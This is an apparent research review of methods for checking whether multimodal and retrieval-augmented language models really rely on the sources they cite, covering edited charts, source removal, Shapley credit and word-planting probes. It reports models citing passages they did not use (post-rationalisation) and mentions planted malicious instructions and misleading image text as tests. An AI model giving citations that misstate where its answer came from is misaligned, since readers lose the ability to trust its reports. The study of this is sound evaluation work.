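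Asking the model directly for the edited value is a check worth copying. If the model can't read that value, an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether it relied on the source.

### Editing the chart, the paragraph or both

We can ask the bicycle question again about an invented city, so that the model can't recall the 31% from memory, and remove the percentage from the caption and alt text. The edited chart shows 34% and the edited paragraph gives 28%. Because the numbers differ, either answer indicates which source the model used.

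Write f(chart, paragraph) for the model's answer. With neither source edited, f(31, 31) = 31. The other three runs can come out in several ways:

| Chart edited: f(34, 31) | Paragraph edited: f(31, 28) | Both edited: f(34, 28) | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 28 | 28 | The answer follows the paragraph |
| 34 | 31 | 34 | The answer follows the chart |
| 31 | 31 | 31 | The edits missed a copy of 31 |
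| 31 | 31 | 34 or 28 | The old value holds while either source still gives it |
| 34 | 28 | 34 or 28 | The answer follows whichever source has changed |

If the city is real, memory would also explain an answer of 31 in every run. It could explain the fourth pattern too, if memory and one unedited source together outweigh the edited one. If the city is invented, the fourth pattern suggests that something about the edits makes them unconvincing. The last pattern suggests instead that the edits attract attention. Running the images through the editor without changing anything would help to check for this.

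Another run can change both sources to the same number, such as 34. If the model then answers 34, its answer depends on at least one of them, and the result isn't complicated by a disagreement between the sources. Abbas and colleagues edited their passages this way, so their experiment shows whether an answer came from the passages or from memory, but not which passage it came from.

All the runs should use the same retrieved sources, since an edited page might otherwise drop out of the search results.

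### Why one source wins a conflict

A chart that loses every conflict with the paragraph may still have contributed to the original answer. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, help to explain how. They showed four small open models an image and a passage that backed different answers, then blurred the image or replaced words in the passage by degrees. The models' preferences shifted gradually, and a simple sum predicted them well:

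preference for the text's answer = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior

Preference here is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The prior is the model's preference when it sees neither source. The researchers estimated the evidence terms by showing the model each source alone, and they counted evidence for the image's answer as negative. When both sources were degraded, the sum of the prior and the evidence terms explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences, depending on the model. A rule in which the model follows only the more convincing source did clearly worse, so the models seem to combine their sources.

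Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the paragraph contributes 3 units towards its own figure, the chart contributes 2 towards its own, and the model has no prior preference for either figure. When the sources disagree, the difference is 1, and the model picks the paragraph's figure about 73% of the time. With only the chart, it would pick the chart's figure about 88% of the time. So a model can usually follow the paragraph in a conflict even when the chart alone would have been enough. If the contributions also add when the sources agree, which the researchers didn't test, both sources contributed to the original 31%.

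The same study offers an explanation for what *Words or Vision* (2025) called "blind faith in text", the tendency of models to follow text that contradicts an image. In Barua and colleagues' data, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, because a passage states the answer while an image needs interpretation. So even the two of the four models that gave images more weight could still follow the text. Mild blur was also enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's on questions about document images. A model could therefore follow a paragraph over an edited chart only because the editing made the chart less sharp.

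Order can matter even more. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with false passages that contradicted what each model knew. They presented each passage either as text or as a picture of the same text, and measured

image-over-text gap = 100 × (image followed − text followed) ÷ (image followed + text followed)

On one dataset, when given only one passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the false passage 2.5 times as often when it came as a picture as when it came as text, a gap of 43. When a picture and a text gave different false answers, their order often determined which one a model followed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever came last, with a gap of −69 when the picture came first and +74 when the text came first. On that dataset, 8 of the 13 models switched which format they followed more often when the order changed. Telling GPT-5.4 to consider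 both sources made it less balanced between them.

These were pictures of text, and charts or photos may behave differently. Still, anyone who edits a chart and a paragraph should test every version with the chart first and again with the paragraph first. If the result reverses with the order, it reflects the position of the sources more than whether they are images or text.

### When the model notices the disagreement

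A model that sees 34% in the chart and 28% in the paragraph could report both. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of photos with contradictory descriptions, treats this as the right response and lists "Conflicting information" as an answer option. Ordinary questions don't give an assistant that cue.

*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models notice real contradictions. The study used 31 scientific papers in which a peer reviewer had found a mismatch between a figure or table and the text. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the papers without being told about the mismatches. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction, and human checks showed that the standard for counting an identification was lenient. In a separate run, naming the figure without calling it flawed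 raised the share of reviews that identified the contradiction from 4.3% to 20.4%.

Finding a mismatch in a whole paper is harder than comparing a chart with the paragraph beside it. Even so, when the chart and paragraph disagree, an experimenter should expect many answers to give one number without mentioning the other.

The answer may also credit the number to the wrong source. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions and asked models about either the image or the caption. The models often reported the contents of the other. In the cycling example, a model making this error might answer "28%, according to the chart" when the chart shows 34%.

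### Comparing the result with the citation

No published study appears to have edited retrieved images and compared the source the answer followed with the source the model cited. Kim and colleagues report no citations, and the studies of conflicting images and text examine only answers or descriptions.

Making this comparison in the run with both sources edited wouldn't show whether a model cites correctly when both sources contain 31. In that run, 34 appears only in the chart and 28 only in the paragraph, so the model can cite correctly just by finding the source that contains the number it has written.

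It is better to take the citation from the unedited run and the evidence of reliance from the edited runs. Suppose 50 unedited answers cite only the chart. When the same questions are run with edited sources, 20 answers follow the chart, 25 follow the paragraph and 5 are unclear. The citation then matches the source the answer follows in 20 of the 45 clear cases, or 44%. The other 25 citations are doubtful, but the chart may still have contributed to some of those original answers, even though the model followed the paragraph when the two conflicted.

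## Removing sources and dividing the credit among them

Researchers can remove a source from the input and measure how much less likely the model becomes to make the same claim. Unlike value substitution, this doesn't require a detail in the source that can be swapped for a plausible alternative, so it also works for claims that contain no number or name. Researchers can read the probability directly from open models. With an assistant that returns only text, they would have to estimate it by running the input many times with and without the source.

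### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the probability of the claim when the input contains only the sources in the set S. The simplest score takes out one source and keeps the rest:

leave-one-out score of *a* = v(all sources) − v(all sources except *a*)

Suppose a passage and an image both contain the answer to a question, and the model gives that answer with these probabilities:

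| Sources in the input | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Passage only | 0.90 |
| Image only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Leave-one-out gives the passage 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and the image 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The scores add up to 0.20, although the two sources together raise the probability by 0.65. Each source scores low because the other is still there when it is removed. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for training data, where two owners who contribute nearly identical material both score close to zero, even if the model depends heavily on what they share.

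Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by adding the sources one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. The passage adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes after the image, while the image adds 0.50 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes after the passage.

- Shapley value of the passage = (0.60 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.375
- Shapley value of the image = (0.50 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.275

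These do add up to 0.65. The other 0.30 is the probability with no source at all, which comes from memory or guessing. For *n* sources the formula is

φ(*a*) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and *a*) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out *a*, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in S come before *a*.

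According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four standard conditions. One of them is that two documents get the same score if they add equally to every set of other documents. That is fair for paying publishers, but it makes it harder to trace an answer to its source. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.30 with neither source, and 0.95 with the passage, the image or both. Each source would get 0.325, even if the model copied the answer from the passage and did not use the image when it had both.

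The scores also fail to show reliance on a source when the model can answer from memory. If it gives the answer with probability 0.95 without any sources, every score is about zero.

Exact Shapley values need one run for every possible set of sources, which means 4 runs for two sources and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for a few documents, and that one step in its calculation unrealistically assumes the documents are independent, when documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. Several approximations need less computation, and *MaxShapley* (2025) evaluates one by comparing its scores with full Shapley values and with the sources that people marked. The first comparison tests how well the approximation reproduces the Shapley division of credit and the second is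 closer to a test of support, so neither shows which source the model relied on.

### Removing sources at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for long text inputs that treats each sentence as a source:

1. Choose a statement from the model's answer.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences from the input and record the probability of the same statement. Repeat this between 32 and 256 times.
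3. Fit an equation that predicts the probability from which sentences stayed in.
4. Use the weights in the equation as the scores.

The equation is linear in the log odds of the statement, where *p* is its probability:

log( *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each x is 1 if the sentence stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to zero. It needs few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

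Fitting the equation to all four rows of the table above, without the LASSO penalty, gives the passage a weight of 2.30 and the image a weight of 1.49. With only two sources, these weights equal the Shapley values of the log odds. With more sources, the regression and the Shapley calculation weight the sets of sources differently, but both average each source's effect over which other sources are in the input.

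The equation assumes that the effect of removing two sentences is the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a case where this nearly holds. This assumption fails when sources are redundant.

The researchers tested whether removing the top-scoring sentences made a statement much less likely, and whether the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. On text questions and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out and the other methods they tried. When they planted malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This test was favourable to ContextCite because a planted instruction seldom has a second copy elsewhere in the input.

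### Copies elsewhere in the document

Facts in long documents often have second copies. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for them in two benchmarks of questions about documents with text and images. In one, 19.5% of the questions they could assess had a full copy of a needed fact outside the evidence annotators marked. In more than half of those, a copy was in the other modality, typically a sentence that repeated a number from a chart. Claude did the labelling, and two people who checked a sample found that its mistakes were mostly missed copies.

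The researchers then covered the marked evidence and repeated only the questions the model had answered correctly. In a second test, they covered every copy they had found. The last column shows a comparison group of facts that appeared in only one place.

| Model | Still correct with marked evidence covered | Still correct with all known copies covered | Still correct when the only copy is covered |
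|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, but the differences are large. For 41% to 56% of these questions, the answer survived the first test but not the second. Covering only one place would have wrongly suggested that those answers didn't depend on the document.

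GPT-6.1 Sol still answered more than half of the questions after every known copy of the source was removed. It may have remembered some of these published documents, guessed, or worked out the answer from related figures that didn't count as full copies.

Covering one region shows whether the answer requires that region, and covering every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used, as with the chart and the paragraph. When Yuan and colleagues applied a removal-based scoring method to these questions, it split the credit among the copies, as Shapley values would.

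### Deleting an image, blanking it or swapping it

A passage can simply come out of the input. An image can come out too, or the experimenter can replace it with a blank picture or an unrelated one. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tried all three on a task about possessive words, and the models' accuracy depended heavily on the choice:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
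|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |

An image's contribution can be measured as the drop in accuracy without it, but the result depends on what replaces the image. GPT-4o's accuracy drops 44 points more with an unrelated picture than with no picture. For Llama 4 Scout, the unrelated picture causes the smallest drop of the three comparisons.

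Each way of removing a source changes more than the evidence available to the model. Deleting an image also changes the format of the input. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) gave models worked examples made of images and captions. Blacking out the example images made little difference to most models, but deleting them helped the LLaVA models and hurt Idefics2, probably because Idefics2 was trained on images interleaved with text. Replacing a chart with an unrelated one preserves the format but gives the model a wrong number to report, so it is more like editing the source than removing it.

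Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, used deletion and a plain grey image together. They asked four open models yes/no questions about where objects are in a picture, such as whether a TV is above a cat, and measured how strongly each model favoured the answer it had given:

image gain = support with the image − the larger of (support with no image, support with a grey image)

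"Support" means the model's preference for its own answer over the opposite one. The image gets credit if the gain in support is above zero. Across the models and two benchmarks, 12.7% to 26.3% of all answers were correct, but the image got no credit for them.

The two controls can give very different results on whether an answer needs its image. Among the LLaVA answers that earned credit on one benchmark, 70% stayed the same when the researchers deleted the image, but only 1.6% did when they replaced it with a grey one. On that benchmark, the image got credit for 94% of LLaVA's "yes" answers and 6% of its "no" answers, probably because a grey picture shows neither a TV nor a cat, so "no" is a sensible reply to it. Liu and colleagues make the same point about unrelated pictures and therefore leave them out of their main score. The colour of the blank mattered much less, since using the image's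 average colour instead of grey left 89% to 99% of the credit decisions unchanged.

A second experiment is closer to the example of the chart and the paragraph. The researchers drew simple scenes and added a note stating where the objects were, so that the image and the text supported the same answer. Of 1,510 correct answers, the image received no credit in 682, because the text (or the model's bias towards one answer) was enough without it. The researchers then reversed the positions in the image and left the note unchanged. In 91% of those 682 cases the model's preference moved towards the new position, and in 32% its answer changed. So the models were often sensitive to an image even when removing it had suggested that it contributed nothing.

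### Shares for images and text

Some researchers add up the credit for all the text and all the images. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue that the usual measure, the drop in accuracy without the image, misses cases where the model used the image and got the answer wrong. Accuracy is then zero with or without the picture. Their method instead estimates a Shapley value for the effect of every text token and image patch on the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. It masks the tokens and blacks out the patches in random combinations. The text share is

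text share = Σ|φ| over text tokens ÷ ( Σ|φ| over text tokens + Σ|φ| over image patches )

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended this to models that write out answers by averaging over the words of the answer. In four models with 7 billion parameters, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total on a standard set of questions about photos. The image counted for more when the models explained their answers. For instance, BakLLaVA's text share fell from 87% to 63%.

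A model can have a high text share and still rely on the photos. The text in this test consisted of the question and the instructions, and a model can't answer without the question. mPLUG-Owl3 had a text share of 85% but answered 86% of the questions correctly, which it could hardly have done without using the photos. Also, because the method takes absolute values, a patch that raises the answer's probability by 0.2 and another that lowers it by 0.2 together add 0.4 to the image's total, even though their effects cancel.

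To compare a retrieved image with a retrieved passage, it makes more sense to keep the question fixed and score only the sources, as in the worked example. There the passage would get 58% of the credit and the image 42%.

### Ten methods on the same claims

Removal scores predict what happens when someone removes a source. Testing whether they also show where a claim came from is harder, because it requires claims of known origin. Abbas and colleagues used the labels from their value-substitution experiment, which mark a claim as coming from memory if it kept the old value when the passages gave a new one. They compared ten methods on the same text-only claims from six models.

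The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, with ties counting as half. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contrast with and without passages, at the disputed number (two methods) | 0.79 |
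| Contrast with and without passages, over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages (four methods) | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against the retrieved evidence | 0.46 |

The two best methods run the model over the finished answer once with the passages and once without, then compare its predictions at the point where the disputed number appears. If the passages barely change the prediction, the claim probably came from memory. One method measures the change in entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), and the other uses Jensen–Shannon divergence (how far apart two sets of probabilities are). *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same divergence to find the sentences that matter to a response.

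Looking at one number helps because most of the dozen or so tokens in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed fact. But the experimenters knew which number they had edited, which somebody checking a real answer wouldn't know. When Abbas and colleagues applied the method to every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Removing passages one at a time (leave-one-out) did worse, and removing them at random did not help. ContextCite, with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.54 for leave-one-out. The researchers argue that removing a passage takes support away from every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. Redundant passages and the model's memory can then hide the effect.

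Most of the ten were the researchers' own versions of published methods. They didn't test any that read attention or other internal activity.

### Did the support checks fail for structural reasons?

Abbas and colleagues argue that a support check can't detect post-rationalisation, however good the checker, because the cited passage does support the claim. They tested four entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, and all four performed at or near chance.

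The argument is sound for ordinary use, when the passages and the model's memory agree. In the experiment, however, they disagreed, and no passage that Qwen2.5-7B cited for a remembered value contained that value. Among claims that followed the passages and had a citation, 96.5% cited a passage that contained theirs. A program that only checked whether the number appeared in the cited text would have reached an AUROC of about 0.98:

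0.965 + (0.035 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.98

The main entailment model scored 0.53 on the same task. On average it gave more support to the memory claims (0.33) than to the claims that followed the passages (0.21), although the cited text contradicted the memory claims and usually contained the number in the others. It may have favoured statements that sounded true, since the remembered dates were mostly right and the edited ones were false.

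The experiment shows that these entailment models are poor at checking numbers, but not that a better model would fail. A fair test of the structural argument would take claims already labelled by the edits and check them against the original passages, where even a perfect verifier should find support for both kinds of claim.

### What the model knew and what it used

The contrast at the disputed number also has a weakness. Abbas and colleagues found that a model's probabilities with the passages present were almost useless for telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages, doing no better than chance on five of the six models. The useful information came from the run without passages, which can only show what the model already knew.

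Models often answer from a passage even when they already know the fact. In the editing experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it already knew the old value. A detector that treats knowing a fact as a sign of answering from memory will wrongly suspect many of those 191 claims. When the researchers looked only at the 220 cases, the method's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Much of its success came from the easier task of separating facts the model knew from facts it didn't.

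The labels probably also make the method look better than it is, because a model with stronger knowledge of the old value is more likely to keep it. A score that measured only the strength of that knowledge would therefore predict these labels fairly well, even if it were unrelated to where the original answer came from. Removal methods don't get this advantage, so the labels may account for part of the gap between them and the contrast.

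### When a flag is worth raising

An assistant could use a detector to mark claims that probably came from memory, so that readers don't take the citation as their origin. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed memory claim cost *c*. If a share *p* of the flags are right (the precision), the average gain from a flag is

gain per flag = *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − 1

This is positive only if

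*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

More than half of the flags must be right if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, but a quarter is enough if a miss is three times as bad.

High precision is hard to achieve when few claims come from memory. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.77 allows. It makes 50 correct flags and 135 false ones, a precision of 27%. Flagging is then worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false flag.

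The detector's precision never rose above 45% in the experiment. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it is not accurate enough to act on, which follows if a false flag and a miss are equally harmful. But they also say that a false flag is less harmful, because it only leads a reader to check a sound citation. At 45% precision, flagging is worthwhile once a miss is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a false flag.

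The benefit still varied widely between models. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, the best policy reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 3% for the Llama model and not at all for the other three. The largest reduction, 46%, was for Qwen2.5-14B when a miss counted five times as much and the detector flagged 35% of the claims. About a fifth of the claims in that calculation came from memory, so flagging every claim without a detector would have reduced the weighted error by 20%.

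## Planting words to see whether the citation moves

Editing or removing a source tests whether the model's claim depends on it. Planting words tests what the citation depends on, while leaving the original evidence in place. An experimenter copies a few words of the model's claim into a source that the model didn't cite for it, then asks the question again. If the model makes the same claim but now cites the altered source, a few matching words were enough to change the citation. This planting probe needs only the model's answers. All the published results come from text.

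### The first planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the probe in December 2024. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. It answered 1,444 questions from real users, each paired with five Wikipedia passages. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases, so the researchers could copy a whole cited phrase into another document.

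In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" stuck on the end. The model cited this passage along with the original two.

| Document that received the words | Cases | Old phrase reappeared | Model cited the altered document | Rate when the phrase reappeared | Rate over all cases |
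|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The researchers report the higher set of rates. They discarded answers in which the old phrase didn't reappear, because those answers had no matching citation to compare.

The 57% is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could easily add another without dropping any. The experiment also had no comparison run without the planted words. The model had already judged the uncited documents relevant, so it might have cited some of them on a second attempt anyway.

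### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and added the missing comparison. They told the model to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so an altered passage could gain a sentence's citation only if another passage lost it.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which states this and comes from his Wikipedia article. Passage 4 summarised "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 had not changed.

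A simple rule picked the words: the four consecutive words of the claim with the most characters. To score the new answer, a program found the sentence that shared the most words with the original claim and checked which passage it cited. The effect of planting is then

effect = P(model cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(model cites the same passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the words were planted in a passage that the retriever had returned but the model hadn't cited. Removing them restores the original input exactly. Because the model always chose its most probable next token, it would then give its original answer again, without citing that passage, so the second term is zero.

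In another version, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. They had to measure the second term for this version, and found that without planted words, the base model and three models trained from it cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

| Questions | Citation moved to a retrieved passage | Rate (95% interval) | Effect with an unrelated passage |
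|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 2.1 points |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. The three sets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The rate on web pages was much lower, and the researchers can't tell whether the kind of text or the longer answers explain this.

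These rates are also far below the 57% for Command R+, but both the models and the rules differ. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, which alone would bring Command R+ down to 39%, and their model couldn't just add a second citation.

### The raw rate of 79% to 90%

Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they chose only passages with a citation, the citation rate before planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in its answer, a drop of 10 to 21 points. The high rate after planting is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalisation on its own.

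When they counted only citations for the claim whose words they had planted, the effect was positive again, at about 11 to 20 points. Only the web-page set, at 10.6 points, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

The fall from 100% also raises a doubt about the main result. On NQ, 11 of 69 passages lost their citations after gaining words from the answer, which word matching can't easily explain. Adding any text to a passage may disturb the answer or its citations, and when the citation rate starts at zero, a disturbance can only raise it.

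Planting four unrelated words would measure this effect, but the study's control only removes the planted words. The results with unrelated passages are less open to this problem because the model almost never cited such a passage without a reason. These results still show an effect on all four sets of questions.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

The same study tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B. The training rewards an agent when its final answer matches a reference answer, and R-Search's training also rewards steps in its search. None of these rewards depends on whether the agent's citations are correct.

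| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent showed a reliable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used unrelated passages or a looser way of counting.

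Khan and Bhuyan calculate that their design had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. A fall that large would halve the base model's rate on NQ, and the rate on RAGTruth is too low to fall that far. The confidence intervals are more informative. On RAGTruth, they rule out a fall of more than 0.7 points for any of the agents, but on NQ, Search-R1's rate could be as much as 6.9 points below the base model's.

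The setting was also unfamiliar to the agents, which normally run their own searches over several turns but here had to answer from five fixed passages. They might cite differently when they can choose what to read. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates come from partly different questions.

### Does a moved citation prove the first one unfaithful?

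Khan and Bhuyan's evidence doesn't quite establish their claim that the four planted words made the model cite a source it hadn't used. Passage 4 was already about the Joker, and with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, it comes close to stating that Ledger plays him. A model told to use only the passages might take that as support. The researchers acknowledge this alternative explanation but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

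In both studies, models cited related documents more often than random ones. This could be because the related documents partly support the answer, or because the models choose citations by matching words and topic.

Wallat and colleagues tried to rule out that their altered documents supported the claims. When Command R+ had cited an altered document, they gave the model that document alone. It produced the original phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had one or all of the documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the altered documents didn't contain the claim. However, they didn't test the same documents without the planted words, so we can't tell how many of those answers came from the model's memory.

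Even if the second citation is wrong, the first may have been faithful. The model could have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times and picked the citation separately by matching words, which would fit van Dort and Heuss's account of citing. It could also have drawn on both passages in the second run, which would make them redundant sources. So 14% is the share of citations that four planted words can move, and the share of unfaithful citations could be lower.

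It could also be higher. Suppose a model answers everything from memory and then cites whichever passage best matches its answer. The article about Ledger contains the whole fact, so planting four words in another passage often won't make that passage a better match. The citation would stay where it was, and the model would pass the probe without relying on any passage.

The result would be easier to interpret if the experimenter also planted the same words in scrambled order, such as "the plays Ledger Heath", which would remove most of the apparent support but keep the matching words. If the citation still moved, the apparent support probably wasn't the reason. The experimenter could also use value substitution on the passage the model first cited. If the answer changes to match the edit, the first citation was accurate, even though planted words could move it.

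### Models that answer differently each time

Khan and Bhuyan could assume that citations wouldn't change without planted words because their model gives the same output for the same input. Commercial assistants usually don't. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved the results of searches that GPT-5.4 had run for everyday questions and had it write answers from them more than once. Whether it cited a given document changed in 15% of cases. A planting test on such a model therefore needs several runs with both the original and the altered sources.

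Presentation can also move citations. Selvam and Ghosh picked pairs of documents that supported the same fact and had a model write two versions of one document in each pair, one in paragraphs and the other with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, while the other document in the pair kept its citations. The wording differed somewhat between the versions, so the layout may not be the whole cause. Planted words should at least match the format of the surrounding text.

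### What an image version would need

No published study appears to have planted words in an image or its caption and checked whether the citation moved there. Hu and colleagues came closest by comparing citation scores with and without captions, but they didn't plant anything in a caption.

Suppose a model answers "Cyclists made 31% of trips", cites a paragraph and doesn't cite a photo of a bike lane. An experimenter could put words from the claim in the photo's caption or draw them in the photo itself. Each version needs its own comparison:

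| Change to the uncited photo | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Claim's words added to the caption | Equally long, unrelated words added to the caption |
| Claim's words drawn in the photo | Unrelated words drawn in the same place and style |

The effect is the difference between how often the citation moves when the claim's words are planted and how often it moves when unrelated words are planted. Runs with the untouched photo would show how often the model cites it without any planted words.

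The choice of words matters more in an image than in a passage. Writing "31% of trips" on a chart adds a data label, so the chart would then support the claim. A fragment without the number, such as "cyclists made", is safer. The experimenter should still show the altered image alone to people, to check that it doesn't support the claim, and to the model, to see whether it can read the words.

Words added to a caption may change the answer as well as the citation. *MoGround* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about an image with and without an irrelevant caption. The caption was most likely to change a correct answer when the model had only narrowly preferred that answer. A planting test should therefore report changed answers separately from moved citations. The comparison text could follow the captions in *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026), which describe the image accurately but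 are irrelevant to the question.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the font size, colour and opacity of words in a picture change how strongly they mislead a model, so both sets of planted words should match in all three. Words added by computer are probably realistic enough, since they affected models much as handwritten words did in *SCAM* (2025), a collection of 1,162 photos containing misleading words.

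*Visual Sanad* (2026) asked models whether quotations from the Qur'an, shown as images, matched the references beside them. Decorative designs often made models accept more wrong references.

Results from planting words in captions may not carry over to words in the picture. According to *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that reason in writing repeat distracting text and return to it several times, but rarely mention distracting images. Words planted in a caption could therefore have more chances to influence the citation than words in the picture.

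The questions could come from *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which 28 models cited numbered images, video frames and passages. One of its tasks uses Wikipedia text turned into images, so an experimenter could plant the same words in a passage and in a picture of that passage. The model would need to cite well already, because if it seldom cites the right image, a change in its citation would be weak evidence of what the planted words did. On questions that draw on several pages, Gemini 3 Flash had a citation F1 of 87%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 10%.

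## Asking the model which input it relied on

Besides reading a model's citations, an experimenter can ask it which input its answer relied on. A reply such as "mostly the chart" is hard to check. But if the model has to say what it would have answered with different inputs, the experimenter can supply those inputs and compare its actual answer with the prediction. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this with multimodal models in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*.

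### Naming an answer and then checking it

In one of their tasks, a model gets a film's plot summary and poster and picks the film's genres from a list of 23. The researchers ask for a self-report in two situations:

- The model has both inputs. After giving its genres, it lists the genres it would have given from the plot alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then run it with each input alone.
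- The model has only one input. It lists the genres it would give if it also had the other one, and states whether its current input is sufficient to settle the answer. The researchers then run it with both.

When the model has both inputs, the prompt includes a warning that "describing an input is not the same as using it" and a note that finding an input irrelevant is normal. The model writes its answer and then its self-report in a single output, so that the report is about the answer it has just given.

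A simple rule turns the answers into an attribution. Let *w* be the answer from both inputs together and *a*(*m*) the answer from input *m* alone:

attribution = every input *m* for which *a*(*m*) = *w*

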